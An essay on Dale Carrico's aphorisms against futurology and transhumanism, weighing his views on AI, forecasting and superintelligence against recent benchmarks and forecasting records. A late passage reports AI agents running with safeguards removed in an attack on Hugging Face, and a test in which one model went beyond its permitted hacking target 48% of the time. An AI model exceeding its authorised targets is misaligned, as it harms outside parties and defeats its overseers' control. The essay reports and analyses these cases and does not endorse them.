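# Dale Carrico's "Futurological Brickbats": aphorisms against futurism

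## What are the Futurological Brickbats, and what ideas stand behind them?

The Futurological Brickbats are about 270 numbered aphorisms by Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught for many years at the San Francisco Art Institute. A brickbat is a piece of brick thrown as a weapon, and by extension a blunt insult. Carrico's target is futurology, his word for the business of forecasting and promoting technological futures, from corporate trend reports to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. He gathered the brickbats on his blog, Amor Mundi, in one long post, the *Futurological Brickbats Anthology* (2009). Some are single-line jokes, such as LXI, "The Futurological Future: Same As It Ever Was." Others are paragraphs of compressed political theory, and knowing the theory makes the jokes easier to understand.

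### Dale Carrico

Carrico received a doctorate in rhetoric from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005, with a dissertation on privacy. That December he posted an introduction to it on the blog under the title *Pancryptics* (2005), a word that suggested to him, among other things, an all-encompassing concealment. He used the word again years later in brickbat CLXVIII, which is about the hidden workings behind every kind of transparency.

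Carrico taught critical theory at the Art Institute. In a syllabus, he presented the subject as an offshoot of the old rivalry between philosophy and rhetoric, beginning with Marx, Nietzsche and Freud (Carrico, 2015). In *thinking what we are doing* (2017), he wrote that teaching it to art students had shaped his understanding of it more than anything else, and that his approach rested on distinguishing literal from figurative language. Many of the brickbats apply this distinction, complaining that somebody has mistaken a metaphor for a fact. For example, he tells people who hope to copy their minds into computers, "You Are Not A Picture of You" (LXXXVI).

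From 2004 to 2008 Carrico was also a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to the people he later ridiculed. The IEET calls its outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that technological progress can do people good if the technologies are safe and fairly distributed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the IEET, had earlier co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, as Carrico (2013) recounts in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*.

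Carrico had been closely involved with the IEET. *Technoprogressives (parts 1 & 2)* (2005), a broadcast interview, introduced him as the institute's Human Rights fellow. Later that year, in *Human Enhancement and Human Rights*, Carrico (2005) circulated the call for papers for a conference the institute was sponsoring at Stanford's law school. By 26 July 2009, the day before the date on the anthology, he was calling the IEET a "stealth-transhumanist outfit". Michel Bauwens, founder of the P2P Foundation, which promotes peer-to-peer cooperation, thought these attacks were heated for personal reasons. In a mailing-list message of May 2009, quoted by Lanham (2009) in *trashing transhumanism*, Bauwens wrote that Carrico had been a transhumanist for many years. Carrico's fellowship at the IEET does not by itself establish this.

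Carrico kept some of the views that had drawn him to the institute after he broke with it. In blog posts from the same month he defended people's right to medical treatments that change their bodies in unusual ways, provided they want the treatment, understand it and are under no pressure. He objected to anyone else deciding which bodies count as "enhanced". In brickbat XIV he calls that ambition eugenic, and he brings the same charge against "bioconservatives", who would ban such treatments to protect an idea of the natural human being. His quarrel with transhumanism is therefore hard to place on a scale from enthusiasm for new technology to fear of it, and he regards the scale itself as part of the problem.

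### The anthology

The post is dated 27 July 2009, but Carrico kept adding to it for years. He describes the order in his headnote as roughly chronological, and the datable references fit this order. Brickbat LXXIII concerns a sleeper who wakes in 2012, CXVII is about Google Glass, the computerised spectacles of 2013, and CCXXV is about the Apple watch, which went on sale in 2015. CCLXIV reads, "I predict that in 2016 futurists will continue to be predictable." If the order is reliable, about three quarters of the collection dates from around 2012 or later, so the post's date is a poor guide to what Carrico could have known when he wrote a given line.

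The list has 270 items, although the last is numbered CCLXXVII (277). The numbering skips nine numerals (XLII to XLIX, and CXXXVIII) and repeats two (XL and CCI). Carrico does not explain the gaps, which may be deletions or mistakes with Roman numerals.

The latest known brickbat is CCLXXVII. Thirteen undatable items follow the one about 2016, so the series seems to have ended that year or soon after. Carrico kept writing, though. He restated the series' themes in Twitter threads in April and July 2016, and the blog was still active in June 2017.

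### Technology, democracy and progress

The collection opens with definitions, so in the headnote Carrico advises readers who want the funnier items to scroll down to the one-liners. In brickbat I he proposes that the words "technology" and "democracy" work more like verbs than nouns. In II he defines technology as the continuing, collective work of extending and remaking what people can do together. He calls this work "prosthetic", in a sense broad enough to include clothing and language. He defines democracy as the continuing effort to give more people more of a say in the public decisions that affect them.

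In Brickbat III, Carrico joins the two in what he calls "technodevelopmental social struggle", the unending argument over which techniques people develop, who pays for them and who gains. He calls the participants "peers" (IV). He distinguishes peers from equals because no two people are alike. A peer is someone who appears in public with a stake in the shared world and a view of it that differs from other people's.

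Carrico's later arguments rely on these definitions. If technology is something that many people do, then nobody can sensibly be for it or against it, and claims that it is "accelerating" have no clear subject. In the 2013 essay, Carrico says there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular artifacts and techniques, some spreading, some stalling, and some already in landfill. Talking as if there were such a thing makes people's choices look like natural events. Here he draws on the French critic Roland Barthes, who described myth as "de-politicized speech", a way of presenting arrangements that could have been otherwise as natural.

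This position is in some tension with brickbat II, which defines technology in general. Carrico can reply that the brickbat names an activity, and that he denies only that technology is a thing. But we can also make general claims about activities. An economist can sensibly say that farming has become more productive, even though farming also consists of many techniques used by many people. The definitions are better read as a demand for particulars, which a speaker can sometimes meet.

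In brickbat VIII, Carrico writes, "All progress is progress toward an end." He concludes that a society can get better at reaching a goal, but its goals do not progress; they only become more numerous or fewer. His example in the essay is athletic enhancement. Training, drugs and surgery may improve an athlete's results, but this is an improvement only to someone who values winning above the damage to health and the other lives the athlete might have led. Speaking of "enhancement" without saying who benefits, for what purpose and what is lost means pretending that everyone already agrees on the answers.

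The first half of this is hard to dispute, but the second is less secure. Many people would call the abolition of slavery progress in societies' aims, as well as in how well they achieve them. Carrico could answer that this judgement relies on a further end, such as equal standing, and so fits his rule. But he also grants in the essay that people can hold ends for good reasons that others may come to accept. If reasons for an end can be good or bad, then replacing a badly supported end with a better supported one looks a lot like the progress he rules out.

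### Futurity and "The Future"

The best-known contrast in the collection, in brickbats V to VII, is between futurity and "The Future". Carrico calls futurity "a register of freedom" and "The Future" "another prison-house built to confine it". He uses "futurity" to mean the openness of the present, in which many people with different interests are acting at once and none of them controls the result. "The Future" is a single picture of what is coming, drawn from one position in the present. He compares it to a funhouse mirror in which the people who drew the picture see their own wishes and fears enlarged.

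The essay gives an example of how such a picture can end an argument. Carrico writes that some United States senators cite futurologists on increasing lifespans when they propose raising the retirement age. He objects that people who work for a living have gained nothing like the extra years in question. Citing futurologists makes a contestable decision about who should work longer look like an adjustment to a fact about the future.

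The philosophy comes from Hannah Arendt, the political theorist whose motto, *amor mundi* or "love of the world", gave the blog its name. Carrico calls her his hero in remarks that appear in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*. He models futurity on what Arendt called natality, the idea that each act, like each birth, begins something new, and nobody can know in advance where it will lead. He also adopts her distinction between power, which people have when they act together, and violence, which works through instruments. On this view, treating history as a process that experts can predict and steer turns fellow citizens into instruments, which is why Carrico calls The Future "a violent occupation of the present" in brickbat CLXI.

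It also explains a slogan that Carrico repeated for years, that every futurism is a retro-futurism (XII). Carrico (2016) admitted in *every futurism is retro futurism* that this sounds slightly paradoxical, since an interest in the future seems progressive by nature. He reasons that people can only build a picture of The Future from what they already know and want, so it carries present arrangements forward under a new name.

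This rules out prediction less clearly than the slogans suggest. In the essay, Carrico accepts that every serious discipline builds models, forms expectations and plans accordingly. In *techniques of futurity against future*, Carrico (2016) insisted that he was not offering rival predictions, and placed his hopes in "education, organization, legislation". But one message earlier in the same thread, he had predicted that artificial intelligence would bring neither a singularity (a supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee) nor a robot apocalypse. Events can support or contradict that prediction like any other.

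### Mainstream and superlative futurology

Brickbat X is the first to compare futurology with religion. Carrico writes that futurologists have only four stories to tell about any device: "Genesis, Resurrection, Ascension, and Apocalypse." He adds that these are plenty for fleecing a flock. He gives no examples, but four of his other targets match the stories in order: the creation of artificial minds, the revival of frozen corpses, the transfer of the self into a computer, and the machine that ends the human race. The joke about fleecing is a serious part of the claim. In a comment on his blog, Carrico (2015) said that religion had never been wholly separable from salesmanship, and that this observation was becoming more prominent in his criticism of futurology.

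As a statement about all futurologists, X is too strong. A consultant who forecasts the price of batteries is telling none of the four stories. The theory Carrico published in the journal *Existenz* is more careful, because there he divides futurology in two. (The journal posted Carrico's essay in March 2014, in an issue dated Fall 2013.)

Mainstream futurology appears in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. It exaggerates in order to sell a product, a policy or a share price. Superlative futurology is the extreme kind, and it promises to lift its believers out of the human condition. Unlike the mainstream kind, it has membership organisations, revered leaders and people who describe themselves as transhumanists. Carrico mockingly calls them and their allies "Robot Cultists".

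Carrico sees a continuum from the television advertisement in which a young model applies anti-ageing cream beside a computer-drawn strand of DNA to the person who expects scientists to thaw and revive them after death. Both the cream and the hope of revival are responses to the fear of growing old, but the hope of revival requires much more faith.

The superlative kind works, on this account, by taking hold of an ordinary public concern and inflating it until it resembles an attribute of God. Carrico describes three such translations:

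| Ordinary concern | What it becomes | Typical forms | Divine model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network security and user-friendly software | Superintelligence | The Singularity, "Friendly AI" | Omniscience |
| Medical research and access to healthcare | Supercapacitation, often with a greatly extended life | Enhancement, uploading of minds | Omnipotence |
| General welfare | Superabundance | Energy too cheap to meter, nanotechnology | Omnibenevolence |

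Carrico developed the scheme gradually. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, which the IEET republished while he was still a fellow there, Carrico (2007) already compared technological hopes with the "omnipredicates" of God and noted that theologians had never comfortably reconciled those attributes. In a July 2009 post, he paired superintelligence with computer security and life extension with healthcare, much as in the later essay, but he paired the dream of tiny all-purpose factories with biochemistry rather than welfare.

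The third row is still the loosest fit, because omnibenevolence requires good will and a machine could make everything plentiful without it. Carrico connects the two on the grounds that unlimited plenty would spare people the political struggle over who gets what, as a loving providence might. This connection makes sense, but it takes more explaining than the other two.

In August 2009 the transhumanist Michael Anissimov quoted Carrico's list of three goals, "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance", called it a perfect summary of what people want and need, and asked how to achieve it. His endorsement made it hard for transhumanists to complain that Carrico had invented the goals. Carrico (2009), in *achievement of superlative futurology*, answered that such aspirations are not the sort of thing anyone achieves. In his view they are more like articles of faith, which give believers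 an identity and a consolation, than engineering targets.

The two sides talk past each other here, and the religious comparison cannot settle their dispute. It may well explain why a promise attracts people and why they hold on to it after a predicted date passes. But it cannot show whether a particular machine or treatment is possible, since a forecast can resemble scripture and still come true. Carrico argues separately that various superlative hopes are confused or lack scientific support, and his case against those hopes has to rest on these arguments.

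In remarks that the P2P Foundation reproduced, Carrico also explains why he aimed so many aphorisms at a movement he considered tiny and silly. He says that superlative stories feed on the panic and greed that technological change already stirs up, and that they simplify difficult questions for journalists in a hurry. In his view, they also help those already in charge present themselves as the only people who understand what is coming. He adds that the Robot Cultists are useful to a critic because they say outright what respectable talk of development and innovation only implies.

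## What do the brickbats say about AI and the Singularity, and how has it held up?

More than thirty of the brickbats concern artificial intelligence, robots or the Singularity. Carrico wrote them before large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and a search found no comments by him on those systems. The brickbats' main claims are that calling software intelligent hides the people behind it, that more computing power and data will not produce intelligence, that the real danger of clever machines is dull people, and that those who fear superintelligence are flattering themselves or distracting everybody else.

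### The people behind the software

In brickbat XCV, Carrico calls artificial intelligence a "fetishistic misrecognition" of relations among intelligent humans that run through computers. The term goes back to Marx, who used "fetishism" to describe people treating a relation between themselves as a property of a thing. In the *Existenz* essay, Carrico cites the geographer David Harvey for the version he uses, in which people credit a technology with agency and lose sight of those who made it and put it to work. For example, when a bank tells a customer "the algorithm declined your loan", it leaves out that somebody at the bank chose the data, set the threshold and decided that no clerk would look at the result. Carrico makes the same point in CCLXVIII, predicting that people who used to say "let the market decide" will soon say "let the AIs decide", and will mean in both cases that the rich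 should decide.

A reader can accept all of this and still think the software is intelligent, because a company can hide behind intelligent software just as easily. Carrico has a separate reason for not calling it intelligent. He thinks human intelligence is intuitive, social and bodily, and grows out of a particular history. The brain, he writes, is "much more like a gland than it is like a computer".

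The opposing view, computationalism, holds that thinking is a kind of computation, so a computer that reproduces the functions of human thought is intelligent, whatever it is made of. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, connects this view with Alan Turing's separation of mind from matter, and ultimately with Descartes. Computationalists tend to define general intelligence by performance, as the ability to solve many kinds of problem without special training for each. Grba's sympathies are closer to Carrico's. He cites Antonio Damasio, Christof Koch and Anil Seth, among others, for the view that intelligence and consciousness are products of biological evolution, and that a programmer cannot simply move them to another material.

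Part of this disagreement is about what "play" means. "Computers no more play games of chess than chess boards do," Carrico writes in CI. If playing means wanting to win and minding a loss, he may well be right, and no victory by a chess program could prove him wrong. But the joke works by leaving out the fact that a chess program, unlike a board, selects moves, including moves its programmers would never have found.

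CCLXXI is funnier but a weaker objection: "Algorithms are no more artificially intelligent than heavy machinery is artificially muscular." An excavator has no muscles, but it digs faster than a crew with shovels, and its bucket is just as dangerous whether or not we call it muscular. Agreeing on how to use "intelligent" would not settle whether a program can solve problems that are new to it, whether some tasks require a body or a life among other people, or whether the program feels anything.

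In CCV, Carrico refuses to attribute either intelligence or agency to an artifact, and warns that people who do so will end up with less of both. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, grants language models agency but denies them intelligence. Attributing agency is the bigger problem for Carrico's political purposes, since people tend to blame whoever acted. But blaming one party need not excuse another. For example, a dog's owner is responsible for its bites even though the dog did the biting.

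### The pile of abacuses

Carrico jokes in CCXXIV that everybody knows a high enough pile of abacuses will "wake up and end history". The joke condenses an argument from the essay about Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling roughly every two years. He says futurists turn this observation into a law about performance, then infer that a thinking machine is inevitable, that one equal to a human being will come soon after it, and that a superhuman one will come soon after that. They never have to explain what intelligence is or how a machine would acquire it. If their ideas about this are as mistaken as they seem to him, he argues, faster chips will no more produce a superintelligence than a growing heap of sand would.

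The argument is sound against that inference. Speed alone does not turn a machine that adds into a machine that reasons, and somebody has to find a procedure that puts the speed to use. But Carrico's conclusion depends on the "if". A pile of abacuses runs no procedure, whereas the engineers who built large language models found one that works. They have a network predict the next piece of a text, adjust it when it is wrong, and repeat this over an enormous quantity of writing. Once they had this procedure, more chips and more data did make the models more capable. Carrico writes in XCVIII that "No matter how big Big Data gets it will still be dumb data." That is true of the data itself, but it does not follow that nothing can learn from it.

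The change is clearest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the research-level ones. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% and says Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Later that month, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes another Epoch AI test, made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

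In CLVI, Carrico accuses AI enthusiasts of crowing over test results that reveal "nothing but their serial failures". That description no longer fits, although it still matters who did the measuring. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, at a cost of about $26,000.

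Undisputed high scores can also mislead. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Test designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, with no comparison to people. They prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train a model for the test. In October 2026 Epoch AI therefore tried models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards it applies to human work. The two highest-scoring models averaged 65%.

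A follow-up in November covered six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

These weaknesses fit Carrico's picture of intelligence fairly well, because people usually learn which findings will matter to their colleagues by working with them. They may also be ordinary shortcomings that the next model won't have. Either way, software that earns about two thirds of the marks on a research institute's own work is far more capable than a pile of abacuses.

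Carrico could reply that the achievement belongs to the mathematicians who posed the problems and wrote the books, and to the engineers who trained the model. But every human mathematician also learned from teachers and books, and we do not usually conclude that the teachers proved the theorem. If he replied instead that intelligence requires a body and a society by definition, no test result could count against him, but he would no longer be making a claim about what machines will be able to do.

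His narrowest claim has held up best. He wrote in the essay only that we should not expect Moore's Law to produce superintelligence "any time soon", and more than twelve years later no machine surpasses people at everything. The computer scientist Cal Newport defended a version of this position in September 2026. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger "won't be nearly enough".

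The laboratories answer that models will design better models, which will design still better ones. Newport dismisses this as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. Grba traces it to Jack Good, Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later extended Good's idea of a self-improving "ultraintelligence" into the Singularity.

The age of the story is weak evidence against it, since people also told stories about flying machines long before anyone built one. Newport makes a stronger point when he asks for technical details. But he also asserts that superintelligence, if possible, is "many, many key technical innovations away", and recent progress makes that distance hard to judge. One reader commented on his essay that the best models scored at most 2% on ARC-AGI-3 in early 2026 and had "completely solved" it by September. With ARC Prize's standard software,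 the later score is nearer 63%, which is still a very large rise in less than a year.

### Artificial imbecillence

Carrico writes in XXXI that computer science really spreads "artificial imbecillence", his coinage for the dulling of human judgment by machines and by the way people talk about them. In LXXII he applies the idea to the Turing Test. Turing had proposed calling a machine intelligent if a person exchanging text with it could not tell it from a human. Carrico answers that a person who cannot tell has become "little better than a bot".

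Carrico's insult has a point, because the result of a test that uses a judge also reflects the judge's standards. Someone who has spent years reading form letters and canned replies may have stopped expecting much from a conversation. But Carrico blames the judge whenever a machine passes, even if the software has improved, so no result could show him to be wrong. To tell whether the judges have got worse or the software has got better, one would have to check whether the same judges could still spot the cruder programs that fooled nobody before.

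In LXIII, Carrico says that far from making our artifacts intelligent, we are becoming superficial and uncritical by using them, and we mistake this for their intelligence. He treats these as alternatives, but a program may become better at mathematics while the people who rely on it become worse. The FrontierMath results therefore count against his claim that machines aren't becoming intelligent, but leave open whether using them makes us less critical.

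That other half needs to be more precise. If progress is always progress toward some end, as Carrico holds, then decline must also be relative to some end. A driver who can no longer read a paper map has lost a skill, but she is worse off only if she will need it. Carrico's worry is strongest when people lose the skill they need to check the machine. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An office that let such a model choose between drafts would tend to throw away the better ones, and its staff would not notice if they had stopped reading closely.

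XCIII applies the idea to the Singularity, which Carrico says will happen when "the way humans talk about machines makes them less intelligent". He blames the vocabulary here rather than the use of the machines. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives some examples of how this might work. He objects to "alignment", the usual term for making AI systems do what people want, arguing that making it the central problem assumes that superhuman machines will exist and that controlling them is a technical matter rather than a political one. He also thinks that people who accept artificial general intelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

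The examples show how a word can keep people from asking a question, but not that it must. Anyone who hears about an aligned system can still ask whose wishes it follows. People can also oppose a technology without thinking it impossible, as campaigners against nuclear weapons have shown.

### Fear of superintelligence

Carrico is rudest about people who think AI may destroy humanity. He calls futurologists' concern with existential risk "infantile attention seeking" (CLXXI). In the second brickbat numbered CCI, he writes, "Superintelligent AI is like chemtrails for rich white tech CEOs," referring to the poisons that conspiracy theorists believe aircraft secretly spray. In CCII he tells anyone worried about superintelligence to worry about their own intelligence.

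He gives a more serious reason in CCXXI, where he calls it nonsensical to ask how we can make robots moral but indispensable to ask how we can make roboticists moral. In CXL he adds that pretending software is people interferes with making networks secure. On this view, if a machine does harm, somebody built it, released it and expected to profit, and talking about the machine's intentions helps that person avoid discussing their own role.

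Later critics have made the charge of distraction in more detail. O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. Meanwhile, governments set up bodies to study hypothetical systems and pay less attention to warehouse workers whose handheld devices already direct their movements and monitor their breaks. Grba points to a commercial motive. Leading companies often argue that only firms with strong internal controls, meaning themselves, should be licensed to develop the most advanced AI. He adds that when an engineer warns that a product is unsafe while building it, we should first doubt the engineer.

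Events in September 2026 fit this account only in part. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay proposing that AI laboratories slow their most advanced research. A company might gain from a slowdown that also binds its rivals.

A business motive is harder to find in what some of Amodei's employees did. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes how the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both sides can use this remark, because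 senior staff know the most about the models and also have the most reason to believe that their work is momentous.

Newport accepts that these people are sincere but thinks they are badly wrong. He is more worried about what the belief leads them to do. His example is the attack in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By his account, OpenAI was eager to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, so it took agents of a fairly common kind, gave them dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran them behind poor barriers. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one finishes before it crashes. The episode illustrates Carrico's CCXXI very well, because people made the decisive choices at every stage.

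OpenAI's next step fits Carrico's view less well. The company drew on the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a rate of 0%.

This is one company's test of its own models, and a model may behave differently elsewhere. But it shows that two systems can differ greatly in how well they keep to a limit, and that engineers can measure the difference and try to change it. Carrico may be right that the question about robots makes no sense if "moral" means having a conscience. But if the word means staying within bounds when a shortcut is available, the question does make sense, and a responsible roboticist would insist on asking it.

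One can also argue that AI is dangerous without using the word "intelligence". The premises are that a program searches for ways to reach a goal, that its builders cannot foresee which ways it will find, and that it has access to something people care about. Grba similarly summarises Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* as arguing that the danger comes from the simple-minded pursuit of fixed objectives and does not depend on the machine having a will to power.

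Grba is less patient with Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public. Grba objects that software built to pursue a set goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But the usual argument treats power as a means to other goals. O'Sullivan, a critic of the argument, accurately describes it as the claim that almost any final goal would lead an AI to seek power and resources. One can doubt that claim without settling whether the machine is intelligent or wants things the way a person does.

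Carrico's remedy in CCVI is sensible for harms on the scale of a break-in. He says the way to stop killer robots is to make sure that the people who make or use them to kill pay far more than they could ever profit. A court could apply the same principle to the hacking of a company without any theory of machine minds. The remedy works less well as the possible damage grows, because no firm can pay for damage that exceeds its own worth, and nobody would be alive to collect compensation after human extinction.

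Newport and Hubinger disagree mainly about how large the damage could become. Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". The attack on Hugging Face shows that a program can do harm its makers did not intend, but not that one could defeat every human attempt to stop it, which would take far broader abilities. Carrico's objections to the vocabulary cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on what future systems will be able to do and how well people can control them. In Olson's report, Amodei admits that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside present systems.

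## What do they say about forecasting, marketing and technology billionaires, and how has it held up?

Carrico distrusts all forecasting, including predictions about what future AI systems will be able to do. Many of the brickbats treat forecasting as a branch of advertising.

### Forecasting as a kind of selling

Carrico says in IX that futurologists take an unsettled struggle over some technology, give it a mood of novelty, nostalgia or inevitability, and sell the mood as a "trend". He writes in CXX that trends are "not ridden but written", and in CXCI that a trend is a kind of story rather than a force experts can detect.

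Carrico writes in LIV that "Futurological predictions are just prescriptions without the courage of convictions." Suppose a consultant tells a supermarket chain that shopping is "moving to" self-service tills. Some managers bought the tills to save on wages, some cashiers objected, and some customers still queue for a human being. The consultant presents all this as a trend and leaves the client to decide only whether to follow it. This lets the consultant recommend the tills without having to defend them. The tills are also already on sale, which illustrates Carrico's claim in LXXVI that advertising rebrands the present and resells it as "The Future".

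Carrico's account of trends as stories describes a certain kind of slide presentation well, but some trends are more than stories. A town can count this year's births and estimate how many children will start school in five years. Somebody still has to argue for building a new school, but the number of children doesn't depend on the story anyone tells about it. Carrico also overreaches when he calls fraud the common denominator of mainstream and superlative futurology (XCII), since a forecaster can be wrong in good faith.

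He is especially scornful of scenarios, the imagined futures that planners use to think about policy. In LXVI he calls futurologists science fiction fans posing as philosophers and policy experts. In LXVII he says that their scenarios lack the plots, characters and themes of real science fiction, and are little more than descriptions of a setting. He had made the same complaint at greater length in a 2009 blog post, *Futurology Is Usually Worse Than Bad SF*. In the comments he added a better objection, that the reasoning is circular. A writer imagines a world in which, say, people live for three centuries, and then "derives" principles for present policy from it, even though the writer's own assumptions produced that world.

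The political communication scholar Dave Karpf raises a different objection in *What we talk about when we talk about The Future*, which draws on his reading of thirty years of WIRED magazine. He calls rosy scenarios "predictions with built-in plausible deniability", because when one fails to come true, its writer can say it was never meant as a prediction. He also thinks professional futurists have an incentive to tell wealthy people what they want to hear, and that planning exercises often let people feel consulted without involving them in decisions about money. The charge of deniability is more serious than Carrico's complaint about plot and character, since the writer of a beautiful scenario could disown it just as easily.

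Unlike Carrico, Karpf makes an exception for people who predict a disaster to prevent it. His examples are the hole in the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug, where people acted on the warnings and avoided the worst. LIV does not fit these cases, because the people giving the warnings hoped to be wrong and said openly what they wanted done.

### Keeping score

Carrico says in CXXIV that futurologists make new predictions to distract people from the failure of their old ones, and in CCXVIII that they scold anyone who expected the old ones to come true. He also has little patience for the obvious remedy, which is to write predictions down and score them. "Futurologists keep confusing making bets with having thoughts," he writes in LII, and in CCLIX he says that a bet is never an argument.

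That is true, and people also win bets by luck. But a bet makes the forecaster say what will happen and by when, and gives them a reason to look for evidence against their own hopes. Someone choosing between a 10% chance and a 30% chance has to think about what would make the event more or less likely.

One of the larger tests began in 2022, when 169 people forecast questions about threats to humanity. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. The forecasters underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

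The same people expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

These errors fit poorly with Carrico's theory, because people who forecast in order to sell AI would have erred in the other direction. But another result supports his low opinion of expertise about the future. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend, although the rules were helped by the many questions about rare events or things that change slowly. The second rule's success also counts against CXCI, because if a trend were only a story,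 extending it should not predict anything.

Forecasters who were more excited about AI also underestimated the industry. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks back at a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the AI tests, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the three reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public worry, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

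Carrico's suspicion fits the people who run AI companies better. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five had been resolved, and only the one about the Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is a tiny sample, and the site chose some of the loudest predictions to track.

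Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is kinder to the executives, finding them only a little too optimistic. Benjamin Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. By his estimate, what the executives promised within six months usually took between six and 18. The two verdicts are compatible, since a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss on a scorecard with deadlines. The delay may matter a good deal to an investor or a worker deciding what to do this year, but by Todd's estimate the executives did usually deliver what they promised.

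Even a scenario can be specific enough to check. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a story about companies racing to build superhuman AI, with figures and dates. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares the story with events. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation was behind. The report also points out an error in one of the project's own graphs. Carrico ought to approve of this, since he said in the comments on his 2009 post that Jamais Cascio was his favourite futurologist because he habitually criticised himself.

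Scoring helps much less with the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tracking forecasters on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, but calls extending such methods to long-range questions an open problem. Carrico's joke in LXVIII, that in twenty years futurologists will still be predicting things for twenty years' time, therefore still largely applies, and futurologists can be paid for such predictions long before anyone can check them.

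Recent results in AI forecasting also complicate LII. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary scored questions. Carrico, who denies that software thinks at all, can take these results as proof that betting well requires no thought. But then his complaint about futurologists would apply equally to the most careful human forecasters, who weigh evidence for a living.

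### Driverless cars, 3D printers and bitcoin

In CLXXXIX, futurists announce that driverless cars, 3D printers and bitcoin will "sweep the world!", and then the toy company Wham-O says the same about Hula-Hoops, Frisbees and Slip'N Slides. The joke is that both are selling a craze. The comparison slightly undercuts the joke, because Hula-Hoops did sweep the world in 1958 and people still throw Frisbees.

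Driverless cars have done best of the three. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Toy crazes rarely keep growing for three and a half years. But eWeek also estimated that at its earlier rate of growth Waymo would probably reach a million weekly rides by early 2026, and it was still well short of that in November. Another of Carrico's brickbats applies to that kind of projection: "Extrapolation always begins as a parochialism and usually ends as an evangelism" (CCXXVI).

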